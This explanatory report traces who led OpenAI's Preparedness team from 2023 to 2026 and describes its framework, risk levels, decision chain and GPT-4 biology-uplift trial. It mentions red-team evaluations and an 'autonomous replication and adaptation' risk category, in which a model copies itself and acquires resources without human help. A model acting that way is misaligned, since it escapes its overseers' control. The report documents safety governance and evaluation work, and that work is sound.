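# Leadership turnover in OpenAI's Preparedness team, from its founding in 2023 to the search for a new head in January 2026

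## What was the Preparedness team set up to do, and what power did its head have?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, formed its Preparedness team in October 2023 to judge whether its most capable artificial intelligence models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into military and industrial computer systems. Aleksander Mądry led the team first, followed by Lilian Weng and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. The team then had no publicly named head from about late March 2025 until early February 2026. OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025. How much the vacancy mattered depends on the head's powers, most of which OpenAI set in the last three months of 2023, first in its announcement of the team and then in a safety policy.

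A frontier model is one that can do more than the most advanced existing models. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and the ones in this report cover areas where a model could cause severe harm. Before releasing GPT-4, for instance, OpenAI hired outside cybersecurity experts, who found that the model could explain some software flaws but did poorly at building attacks on them. A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model.

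### The October 2023 announcement

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 as part of its contribution to the UK AI Safety Summit. In July, OpenAI and other leading AI companies had made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. In the October announcement, OpenAI said it needed to work out how dangerous frontier models are when people misuse them, how to monitor them and protect against their dangerous capabilities, and what a thief could do with stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

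OpenAI gave the team four areas of risk to cover: persuasion tailored to the individual; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; and "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means a model copying itself and acquiring resources without human help. The team would run evaluations in these areas and internal red teaming, in which staff act as attackers and try to draw harmful behavior out of a model.

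The announcement also made the team responsible for writing and maintaining a Risk-Informed Development Policy. In it, OpenAI would explain how it tested frontier models, what protective actions it would take, and who would oversee the process and be accountable for it. In an update for the UK summit, OpenAI (2023) was already calling the planned policy a Preparedness Framework. The company had decided against "Responsible Scaling Policy", its rival Anthropic's term, because a better algorithm can make a model much more capable without a large increase in scale.

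OpenAI already had two other safety groups. Safety Systems made current models safe to deploy, and Superalignment studied how to keep hypothetical future systems much smarter than people in line with human intent. The Preparedness team covered the models in between, evaluating the most powerful ones while OpenAI was still developing them, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

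The team was very small for such a broad job. When Mądry spoke to Axios in December 2023, it had four members, including him. He expected it to grow to 15 to 20, about the size of each of the other two groups.

### Four categories, four levels

OpenAI published the promised policy, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023, a month after it fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mądry said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* that he and his team had worked out the details over the previous couple of months, and that the guidelines put into writing many processes OpenAI had already followed.

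OpenAI counted a risk as catastrophic if it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. It tracked four categories of such risks: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Model autonomy was broader than October's "replication and adaptation" category because it also covered a model's ability to do AI research.

Each category had four levels of risk, from "low" to "critical". The cybersecurity category shows how far apart the levels were meant to be, and what OpenAI could still do with a model that remained at each level after safeguards.

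| Level | What the model can do in cybersecurity | What OpenAI may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help attackers with little beyond tasks such as translation | Develop and deploy it |
| Medium | Make skilled operators markedly faster at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they need | Develop and deploy it |
| High | Find and demonstrate valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carry out such an operation from a detailed plan | Develop it further, but not deploy it |
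| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Neither, apart from work to make it safer |

A single category was enough to trigger these limits, so OpenAI could not release a model that scored "high" on cybersecurity and "low" on everything else.

OpenAI planned to score every model twice. To find the pre-mitigation level, the team would test versions without safeguards, including ones it had deliberately trained further for a particular misuse, to see the worst case. To find the post-mitigation level, the team would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. Only the post-mitigation score determined whether OpenAI could deploy the model or develop it further. The pre-mitigation score determined how tightly the company had to guard the model against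 theft. If that score was "high", or was forecast to be, OpenAI had to harden its security.

OpenAI could therefore release a model rated "high" before safeguards, provided that safeguards lowered its rating to "medium". These could include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, removing material from its training data, or limiting access to trusted users. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a long commentary from December 2023, Zvi accepted this logic only in part. He objected strongly to counting safeguards at the "critical" level, arguing that a model with such abilities is already dangerous during training. He also thought several of the thresholds were too high.

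OpenAI called the thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. The sample scorecard in the framework held no real results. One of its sample tests measures whether trained biologists write better instructions for producing a dangerous agent with a search engine and a GPT model than with a search engine alone, but the framework has the letter X where the percentages should be. Most of the science the policy relied on had not yet been done, and the team's job was to do it.

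### The team's duties

OpenAI assigned the team a long list of work in the 2023 framework:

- **The scorecard.** The team designed and ran the evaluations, gathered evidence of real misuse, and kept each category's score up to date. It had to test before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.
- **A monthly report.** This went to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee that the framework created, and also to OpenAI's leadership and its board of directors. It included any protective steps that the team thought necessary.
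- **Forecasts.** Some safeguards, security above all, take months to build, so the team had to warn of a rising risk before a model reached it.
- **The search for unknown risks.** The team looked for dangers outside the four categories and argued for adding them where the evidence was good enough.
- **Changes to the framework.** The team checked that the risk levels still made sense and could propose new wording, with the evidence for and against it. Other teams could propose changes too.
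- **Safety drills.** The team managed rehearsals for a fast-moving emergency, which the SAG was to call for at least once a year. It also helped to arrange audits by outside experts.

As part of its search for unknown risks, OpenAI opened a contest for ideas about how people might misuse its models, launched with the October announcement. It offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for its services and planned to look for recruits among the best entrants. The contest drew hundreds of entries, and the winning ideas included tampering with patients' doses and crashing planes by interfering with radio frequencies. OpenAI reported that about 70% of entrants stressed how models could help with malicious persuasion.

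OpenAI later gave the drills lower priority in version 2 of the policy, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in favor of continuous testing of its safeguards.

### How a report became a decision

The Preparedness team produced findings, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

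OpenAI's leadership created the SAG and, in consultation with the board, appointed its members and chair. Membership rotated every year. When members disagreed, the chair decided for the group. OpenAI asked the SAG to keep its recommendations as narrow and undisruptive as safety allowed, and to treat a pause in development or deployment as a last resort that might prove necessary.

The framework gives an example of how this process works. The Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting a model. It updates its estimates using the new technique and forecasts that cybersecurity risk will reach "critical" within six months, when a new model finishes training. The team includes the forecast in its report. Because the danger is severe and close, it also requests the fast track, under which the SAG takes up a report urgently.

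The SAG accepts the evidence and the CEO agrees, so the rule on development takes effect. OpenAI stops training the model until it has safeguards that will hold the risk at "high" or below, and it tightens security against attackers who would now want to steal the model. The SAG consults the relevant teams and draws up the safeguards, the CEO approves the plan, and the board lets the decision stand.

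The Preparedness team then tests the model every month, with and without its safeguards, and concludes that the safeguards keep the risk at "high". If OpenAI can find qualified outside auditors, they confirm the finding before the company resumes the development that would take the underlying model to "critical".

In OpenAI's example, the team's evidence is used first to raise the alarm and later to show that the safeguards work. But training stops only after the CEO agrees with the forecast. Everyone in the example agrees, so a disagreement would fall under the general rules. Under those rules, if the CEO had rejected the forecast, training would have continued unless the board intervened. The directors would at least have known about the forecast, because they received the monthly report automatically. They could review and reverse a decision, but the team could not make them do so.

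The SAG could not delay a decision either. OpenAI added a note that the group had no ability to "filibuster", so leadership could act without its participation.

### The limits of the head's authority

OpenAI's 2023 framework gave duties to the Preparedness team, to the SAG and its chair, to leadership and to the board, but it did not mention a head of the team or reserve a seat on the SAG for one. Mądry (2023) nonetheless used the title at a US Senate forum on AI twelve days before the framework came out, in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*. He told the forum that his team would report its findings and recommend changes, and that a new advisory body would "inform safety decisions", but he did not claim the power to make those decisions himself.

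On paper, then, the head had the same powers as the team, which could test, report, ask for urgent attention and propose changes. The head could not set a model's official score alone. In another of the framework's examples, the team raises a new model's persuasion risk to "high", and the SAG chair and then leadership must each accept the new level.

OpenAI and its technology partner, Microsoft, already ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. The board had reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that it would use the lessons in designing the Preparedness Framework, but it did not give the Preparedness team the same power to approve deployments.

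Zvi saw this as the main weakness of the structure. Decisions to proceed and decisions to halt went through the same process, and no one in it could insist on a halt. He would have required the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board all to approve a risky deployment, and would have let any of them order an immediate halt in an emergency. He compared the structure to the space shuttle Challenger launch, which engineers could advise against but not prevent. He did welcome the board's explicit right to overrule decisions, because it let directors respond to a bad one without firing the CEO.

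The head still had real influence, mostly through control of the evidence. The 2023 thresholds were loose, so a model's rating depended a good deal on which tests the team built and how hard it pushed the model to show what it could do. A weak test could leave a dangerous model rated "medium" without any decision by more senior people. The team could also inform the board directly through its monthly report, although the SAG chair, leadership or the board could change how often the report went out. The head had no veto over launches, but a vacancy could leave no single person responsible for the tests and forecasts that everyone more senior relied on.

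Some coverage of the job advertisement in December 2025 said that the head could stop a launch, but neither version of the framework gives the head that power. A similar mistake appeared soon after the policy did, in the headline of SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023), which gave the safety team a power that the article correctly attributed to the board. The 2025 advertisement was for a job leading the technical strategy and execution of the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). By then the 2025 framework was in force. It kept the final decision on every deployment with OpenAI's leadership, repeated the note about the filibuster, and again did not mention a head of the team. A later policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, does mention the post,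 listing the Head of Preparedness as one of seven officers and bodies that may propose updates to the document.

The power to stop a launch over leadership's objection belongs to the board, which has had a Safety and Security Committee to oversee major model releases since May 2024, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the four-member committee, and Fortune (2025) reported that it can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had delayed model releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

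## Why was the first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved after nine months?

In mid-July 2024, nine months after announcing the Preparedness team, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to research on how models reason through a problem before answering. The company said that it wanted him for an important research project and that it was unifying its safety work. Unnamed people told reporters that both he and safety had lost standing at the company. OpenAI's account is better sourced, but nearly all of that sourcing comes from OpenAI itself.

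Mądry is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He had taken leave from his roles as director of its Center for Deployable Machine Learning and as a faculty leader of the MIT AI Policy Forum, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

### How Mądry described the job

Mądry set out his plans in a written statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in December 2023 and, three days later, in a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023). In the talk, he distinguished OpenAI's three safety teams by who was doing the harm. Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's own products, Superalignment about bad AIs harming people, and Preparedness about "bad people doing bad things with AI".

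The slogan described only part of the team's job. One of the team's four areas was model autonomy, where a model could be dangerous even without a malicious person using it. Mądry also told the audience that he cared about any catastrophe, whether or not it threatened human existence. His team had to measure and forecast the danger, and also work out procedures and partnerships to protect the company and the world.

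Mądry thought the field had very little science so far, and he supported a listener's suggestion of a peer-reviewed conference. He said that elaborate stories about how things could go wrong helped the team widen its search, but that the team then had to find out whether each risk was real. He was strictest about reassuring answers, and thought anyone who said a risk had not yet arrived needed a very good basis for it. He described the same aim to the senators as moving the discussion "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements".

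Mądry wanted safeguards in place early, because measuring a model's dangers only after it was already doing serious harm would be too late. These safeguards included protection against theft, since models become more attractive to thieves as they gain abilities. He also argued that nobody would foresee some dangers, which would appear only once large numbers of people used a model. This was one reason OpenAI released its models in careful steps.

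Mądry described weighing AI's benefits against its risks as the core of the team's mission, and did not present himself as someone there to slow the company down. He told the Senate that OpenAI had to take catastrophic risk seriously partly so that people could enjoy AI's benefits. He said the Safety Advisory Group would include people from product and research as well as from the safety teams.

One listener objected that a group of only OpenAI staff would share the outlook of people who choose to work there. Mądry agreed that this could lead to groupthink and said that OpenAI had ways to get outside advice. He added that the company planned to publish at least some versions of the team's monthly reports, though it would be careful with details about capabilities.

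### July 2024, by date

OpenAI was already losing safety leaders when it moved Mądry. In May 2024 co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the Superalignment team, announced they were leaving, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he listed preparedness among the subjects that deserved much more of the company's effort. In June current and former employees published an open letter about weak oversight of AI companies and the lack of protection for whistleblowers.

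Mądry himself still seemed secure. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May, he was an original member, alongside Altman and other directors, according to the newsletter Obsolete's April 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

On 12 July The Washington Post reported warnings from employees that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model (Whistleblower Network News, *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*). Between 15 and 19 July, OpenAI told its staff about Mądry's new role but made no public announcement. On 22 July five senators wrote to Altman about the company's safety practices.

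The Information, a technology news site, broke the news on Tuesday 23 July, reporting that Mądry would do fundamental work on reasoning. CNBC confirmed the move through its own unnamed sources. The same day, Altman posted on X that Mądry was working on a new and very important research project. He added that two other OpenAI executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over the team "as part of unifying our safety work", Kaur and Biswas reported for Reuters.

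Altman's post and a spokesperson's statement to Reuters confirm the change of leadership, but the other details have weaker support. The claims that OpenAI told staff a week earlier and that the new job was about reasoning come from The Information's account of the internal announcement and from CNBC's unnamed sources. Altman did not mention reasoning in the words Reuters quoted. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*, The Information relied on one person familiar with the matter for its report that Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher, would manage much of the team's work.

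### Promotion or demotion?

OpenAI told its staff that Mądry would have a "bigger role within the research organization", and its spokesperson repeated this to Reuters. The company told CNBC that he would continue to do core AI safety work. Fortune (2025) later described the job as related to AI reasoning, with safety "a related part", which is a much smaller safety role than running the team that tested for catastrophic risks.

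A person who had seen the internal announcement told The Information that the new role looked far less prominent than the old one. This does not really contradict OpenAI's account. In September 2024 the company released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, so reasoning was important to its plans. Mądry could have gained influence over what OpenAI built while giving up a post in which he had spoken for the company at the Senate and led a team that reported to its leadership every month.

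The other reason, unifying safety work, fits what had happened that spring. OpenAI had divided safety among three teams in 2023, and only two remained after May. Weng was the company's safety lead, so giving her a share of the Preparedness team brought it closer to the rest of the safety staff. This explains why OpenAI would combine teams, but not why it took Mądry out instead of putting him in charge of the combined work. Altman's only explanation for that was the research project, and he didn't say what it was. Mądry did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

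The harshest judgment of the move came nine months later from a former senior employee, who told Obsolete anonymously that Mądry had for a time been the only staff member working mainly on safety who was "empowered at all". The remark is hard to check because the employee gave no date and no example of what Mądry could do that others could not. It cannot mean that he was the only senior person working on safety, because Weng and John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, also sat on the original Safety and Security Committee and were still at the company in July 2024.

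If the employee was nevertheless right about Mądry's influence, it would have come from his own standing at OpenAI, because the 2023 framework never mentions a head of the team. His successors could not inherit that standing with the title, so moving him would have weakened the post even though the team's written duties stayed the same.

The Information's headline suggests that Mądry and Altman had fallen out, but it is too little to establish that Altman moved him because of a quarrel, let alone one about safety. The headline called Mądry "a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman" and used the verb "removes," which is harsher than the "reassigned" in the article's first sentence. CNBC and Reuters reported no falling-out, and Mądry stayed at OpenAI for almost two more years.

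### Did the senators' letter cause the move?

The senators' letter to Altman did not force Mądry out, because OpenAI told its staff about the move before the senators wrote. CNBC reported that OpenAI made the decision less than a week before the letter, and Obsolete mentioned the two events together again in 2025. The order of events depends on unnamed sources, but they would have to be badly wrong for the letter to have caused the move. The senators dated the letter Monday 22 July, and by Tuesday Altman was already naming the new leaders. The senators' offices could have warned OpenAI before sending the letter, but neither CNBC nor Reuters reported that they did.

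The senators do not seem to have been reacting to the move either. The US Senate letter (2024), signed by Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King, mentions neither Mądry nor the Preparedness team. The senators cited recent press reports as their reason for writing, and those reports appeared between 17 May and 13 July, before OpenAI announced the move internally.

They asked twelve questions and wanted answers by 13 August. They first asked whether OpenAI would honor its promise to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on AI safety research. They also asked whether the company would stop enforcing agreements that barred employees from ever criticizing it, how it protected its models from theft, whether independent experts could test its systems before release, and whether it would let US government agencies test its next foundation model before deployment.

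The senators and OpenAI may have been responding to the same criticism. The Washington Post's story of 12 July was about rushed safety tests, and testing was the Preparedness team's main work. OpenAI changed the team's leadership within days of the story. But only the timing connects the story to the change, and a company would normally need more than a week to find an executive a new role and choose two people to replace him.

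According to an August 2024 article that CapEdge reposted, OpenAI denied cutting corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. By then the company had replied to the senators and told them about a new "Integrity Line" for employees to report concerns. Two other Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, asked it to explain those replies further.

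### What Mądry did next

OpenAI did not name the research project in its July 2024 statements, and it is unclear what became of it. The subject and release date suggest it was o1. But Altman had called the project new, and o1 came out less than two months later, so Mądry may have been working on a later stage of the same research.

In May 2026, Mądry announced that he was leaving OpenAI for a new venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which summarizes a report in The Verge. The summary dates his move to reasoning work to "last summer", which is a year too late.

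He was away for about five months. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported on 23 October that he was returning to work with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. His subject was again the dangers of AI, according to Money.pl's *Polak wraca do giganta AI* (2026), which ran its interview with him under a quotation calling for "far-reaching caution". Money.pl's *Nikt nie jest przygotowany* (2026) reported that, in the same interview series, he discussed an essay in which Pachocki had written that he feared nobody was prepared. A week later, Wirtualna Polska's *Prof. Mądry o sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) described his new task as looking after the safety of the most powerful models.

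His return makes it less likely that he was moved in 2024 because of a lasting break with OpenAI's leadership over safety, since the company wanted him back for safety work and he agreed. It fits equally well with OpenAI's original account, that it moved him where it needed him, and with the possibility that OpenAI thought in 2024 it could spare its head of Preparedness for other research, then changed its mind once its models had become far more capable.

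## How did the post pass from two leaders to none?

When Altman reassigned Mądry in July 2024, he gave the Preparedness team to two executives, Lilian Weng and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. Weng left OpenAI four months later. Quiñonero Candela led the team until about 24 March 2025, when he became an intern in another part of the company, and OpenAI did not name a successor. News articles about the December 2025 job advertisement gave dates from July 2024 to July 2025 for the start of the vacancy.

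### The two successors

Altman may have meant the arrangement to be temporary. Reuters paraphrased his post as saying the two would take over the team "in the meanwhile", but it is unclear what he planned to do next.

Weng was the better established of the two. She joined OpenAI in 2018 after working as a data scientist and software engineer at Facebook, Dropbox and the lending company Affirm, according to Rafieyan's Business Insider profile, *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*. She spent her first two years there on robotics and later built the company's first applied research team, which launched early tools for outside developers, including one that screens text for harmful content. She went on to lead Safety Systems, and by late 2024 she was vice president of research and safety. Preparedness therefore added to a job that already covered much of OpenAI's safety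 work.

Quiñonero Candela had been at OpenAI for only about four months. He had a doctorate in machine learning and had worked at Microsoft on making search ads more relevant. In more than nine years at Facebook, he built the group that supplied machine learning to the whole company, then led its technical work on responsible AI. He had also advised the Spanish government on AI. He came to OpenAI from LinkedIn, where he worked on fairness.

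OpenAI first put him on a "tiny team" in Safety Systems that studied how people interact with AI. In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a public interview from July, he said the company then asked him to help with Preparedness, a job that was "not on my bingo card". He praised the team for designing tests that gave a quantitative answer about catastrophic risk, instead of "vibe-based discussions".

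Altman kept the Preparedness team and changed its leaders. Both new leaders came from Safety Systems, which fits his explanation that he was unifying the company's safety work. The Obsolete Newsletter wrote in October 2024 that OpenAI had instead handed Mądry's safety duties to a different team and in effect made them a lower priority, but it gave no evidence for the lower priority.

### Weng's exit and the other departures of 2024

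Weng announced her resignation in early November 2024, with 15 November as her last day. According to VOI's *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI*, she wrote that after almost seven years she was ready to start again and do something new. She said she was proud of the Safety Systems team and wished her colleagues well. Her friendly note is weak evidence of why she left, but nothing she did afterwards suggests a lasting quarrel. She co-founded an AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, with OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. TNW's *She left the AI race over her health* reported that she returned to OpenAI in July 2026 to work on AI that improves itself.

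Johannes Heidecke took over Safety Systems from Weng, according to TNW, while Quiñonero Candela kept Preparedness.

OpenAI lost many safety staff in 2024, but most of the best-known had no role in Preparedness. Sutskever and Leike had run Superalignment, and Schulman, who left for Anthropic in August, had led alignment work. Miles Brundage, who left in October, advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI and said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally, Fortune (2024) reported, whereas Leike said he had reached a breaking point with its leadership. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish, and wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April, told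 Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" as the company marginalized people focused on AGI safety and preparedness. His figures are his own estimates and mainly cover research on controlling future AI, so they don't establish how many people left the Preparedness team. But the departures left OpenAI with fewer experienced safety leaders who could have taken over the team when Quiñonero Candela gave it up.

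### Quiñonero Candela's time alone

Quiñonero Candela wrote on his LinkedIn profile, copied in Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, that he led the preparation of the 2025 framework and chaired the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). He also wrote that his team produced and oversaw every system card and the scorecards the framework required. OpenAI separately confirmed that he was closely involved in the new framework.

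If the profile is right about the SAG, he had considerably more formal power than the headship alone gave him, because the chair had final authority within the group. For at least part of his tenure, he would have both run the team that tested the models and chaired the committee that judged its results. This could have made decisions faster, but it would have removed one of the few independent checks between the team and OpenAI's leadership.

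Quiñonero Candela stopped chairing the SAG before he stopped leading Preparedness. In mid-April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the SAG for two months, so the change came in about mid-February. He seems to have still been leading Preparedness that month, based on what Natalie Cone, an OpenAI employee, said when she interviewed him in July. She remembered him making time to help with a concert she was organizing, even though his team was "always swamped" with work that had to be finished before OpenAI could release its products.

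By his own account, Quiñonero Candela was already "wrapping up my stint on preparedness" at the end of 2024. He had been a manager since 2009 and felt more and more like an impostor because he sat in meetings about technology he had not built. When Altman told him the company needed more leadership and asked whether he was interested in another, bigger role, he replied that he wanted to be an intern.

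He told this story as OpenAI's head of recruiting to more than 11,000 people, many of them interested in working there, so he was unlikely to complain about how the company treated safety. But he had given the same reason on LinkedIn three months earlier, and it fits his later move, in February 2026, from recruiting to another hands-on technical job at OpenAI. There is no good evidence that he left Preparedness over a disagreement about risk.

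His account also makes surprise a less likely explanation for the lack of a successor. Before he left, he was discussing other jobs with Altman and, if he remembered the timing correctly, had been winding down his work on Preparedness for about three months. OpenAI had time to choose a replacement, or at least to decide against having one.

### How the exit became public

Quiñonero Candela made the change public himself on 14 April 2025, writing on LinkedIn that he had "turned it all upside down" three weeks earlier and become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. His profile now listed him as the former Head of Preparedness. Obsolete reported the next day, in its headline, that he had stepped down "abruptly", though by his own account he had been preparing to leave for months.

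OpenAI made no announcement about Quiñonero Candela, just as it had made none when it first moved Mądry. But on 24 March it announced, in *Leadership updates* (2025), that three of its leaders were taking on additional responsibilities. By his count, Quiñonero Candela had started his internship at almost exactly that time.

When Obsolete asked about his exit, the spokesperson said that he had been "really closely involved in preparing the successor to the preparedness framework" and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity", but that he was focusing for now on other areas that excited him. The spokesperson did not name a new head, and said that several teams now shared the work. OpenAI published the 2025 framework around noon that day, shortly after Obsolete had asked for comment and about three weeks after the former head had stopped running the team.

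It is unclear whether Quiñonero Candela did any more work on Preparedness. As an intern, he tested how well OpenAI's models answered real health questions and co-authored HealthBench, a public set of tests for such answers. He also rewrote part of the company's code, after about 15 years away from programming. OpenAI's chief people officer then asked him to run recruiting, and he accepted after thinking about it for about a week.

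### When did the vacancy begin?

Mashable's *OpenAI looks to hire a new Head of Preparedness* (2025), citing Engadget, reported that OpenAI had not had a "dedicated" head since July 2024. But Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* reported that Weng and Quiñonero Candela had taken over the role, not that it had been vacant since then. Fortune also suggested the July 2024 date by calling Mądry the "previous" head and skipping both successors.

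The post was vacant from July 2024 only if a head must have no other major duties. Weng clearly had others, and Altman's "in the meanwhile" suggests that he saw her and Quiñonero Candela as stand-ins. But the case for a vacancy is weak after Weng left, when Quiñonero Candela was running the team alone. OpenAI called him the former Head of Preparedness in *Virtual Event*, its page advertising the July interview. The business news site Quartz wrote that executives had stepped in to cover the role after Mądry, but it too gave Quiñonero Candela the title.

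Engadget reported that Quiñonero Candela announced his move from Preparedness to recruiting in July 2025, and Mashable concluded that the post had apparently been empty since then. SiliconANGLE also wrote that his move had left the role without a "dedicated permanent head". All three leave out the three months he spent as an intern between the two jobs. He must also have started recruiting slightly earlier, in late June, because he said in the interview on 24 July that he was in his fifth week as a recruiter.

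The evidence best fits him leaving Preparedness for the internship in late March 2025. The LinkedIn post of 14 April dates the start to three weeks earlier, which is 24 March. OpenAI's own biography of him says the internship lasted three months, and counting back from late June gives the same week. The spokesperson also referred to his work on Preparedness in the past tense in April, well before he moved to recruiting.

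The exact day is less certain, because "three weeks" and "three months" are both round figures. The Stackforce copy of his profile dates his move from Preparedness to the internship to April, but it gives only months and is unreliable on his time as head. It lists him as head from March 2024, when he joined OpenAI and Mądry still had the job. He had also handed over some of his duties before he left, so the team may have lacked a fully engaged leader for some weeks before 24 March. But that depends on how much he was still doing, and he remained the team's named leader.

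OpenAI waited about nine months, as long as Mądry's tenure, before advertising the post in December 2025. Counting from July 2024 would make the wait about 17 months, and counting from July 2025 would make it about five.

The table lists everyone who led the team, including Dylan Scandinaro, who eventually filled the vacancy. He had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, and Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

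| Leader of the Preparedness team | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | October 2023 to mid-July 2024 | About 9 months |
| Lilian Weng and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July to mid-November 2024 | About 4 months |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela alone | Mid-November 2024 to about 24 March 2025 | About 4 months |
| Nobody publicly named | About 24 March 2025 to early February 2026 | About 10 months |
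| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | About 5 months |

The post was vacant for longer than any one person led the team. Quiñonero Candela led it for about eight months over two periods, slightly less time than Mądry. Scandinaro's tenure ended when he moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team at that point.

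## Who did the work beneath the heads?

Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher who graduated from Harvard in 2020, joined the Preparedness team in its first weeks and ran much of its daily work after OpenAI reassigned Mądry in July 2024. She and at least one other early recruit stayed through 2024 while the team's leadership changed. Some of their colleagues left. There is much less evidence about the staff in 2025, when the team had no named head.

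### The first recruits

When OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, an employee posting as leopold advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about AI risk. The notice named Mądry as the leader and two "early team members", Tejal and Kevin. Kevin was almost certainly Kevin Liu, who is listed second, after Patwardhan, on a study the team published three months later. Mądry, Tejal and Kevin would be three of the four people Mądry counted on the team in December.

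OpenAI was hiring research engineers and a "National Security Threat Researcher". According to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, Mądry wanted national security experts from outside AI, and the team was starting talks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency. The team needed both engineers and security experts because an engineer can build a test of a model's answers about biology but may not know whether those answers would help a real attacker.

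OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, lists Patwardhan as "Preparedness lead". That title may have covered only her work on GPT-4o. For o1, in September, OpenAI listed her as one of eight safety leads and listed Weng and Quiñonero Candela separately under safety leadership.

### The biology trial

The team's study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), came out on 31 January, six weeks after the 2023 framework. It tested whether GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), helped people plan a biological attack more than the internet alone did.

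OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 got a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

Gryphon Scientific, a company with biosecurity expertise, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of an attack from the first idea to the release. Outside experts marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

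Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. On completeness, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.82 points higher and students with it scored 0.41 points higher. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 made people faster or more inventive.

None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI had made many comparisons, so it set a stricter standard for each to avoid being misled by chance. If it had tested only total accuracy, the result would have been significant. With 25 people in each of the four groups, the trial could reliably detect only very large effects. OpenAI acknowledged that this was a poor fit for safety work, where missing a real danger can do far more harm than a false alarm.

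The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the results. The trial was too small to rule out a larger effect, so the words "at most" are hard to defend. Participants also had only five hours, and their version of GPT-4 could not browse the web. But the trial tested only whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything in a laboratory. OpenAI found that much of the dangerous information was already online, and thought a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold an attacker back.

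The trial gave OpenAI a working test, with results, for one of the framework's four categories. The 2023 framework had only sketched such a test. OpenAI wanted the test to serve as a "tripwire", a warning that a model needed more caution and further testing. But the company did not yet know how much extra help would be dangerous, so it could not say what score should trigger the warning.

The team used much the same design on GPT-4o, again comparing experts and novices with and without the model. It added automated tests, which avoid the high cost of recruiting and supervising people. After reviewing the team's results in all four categories, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended a rating of "low" for biological and other CBRN threats, cybersecurity and model autonomy.

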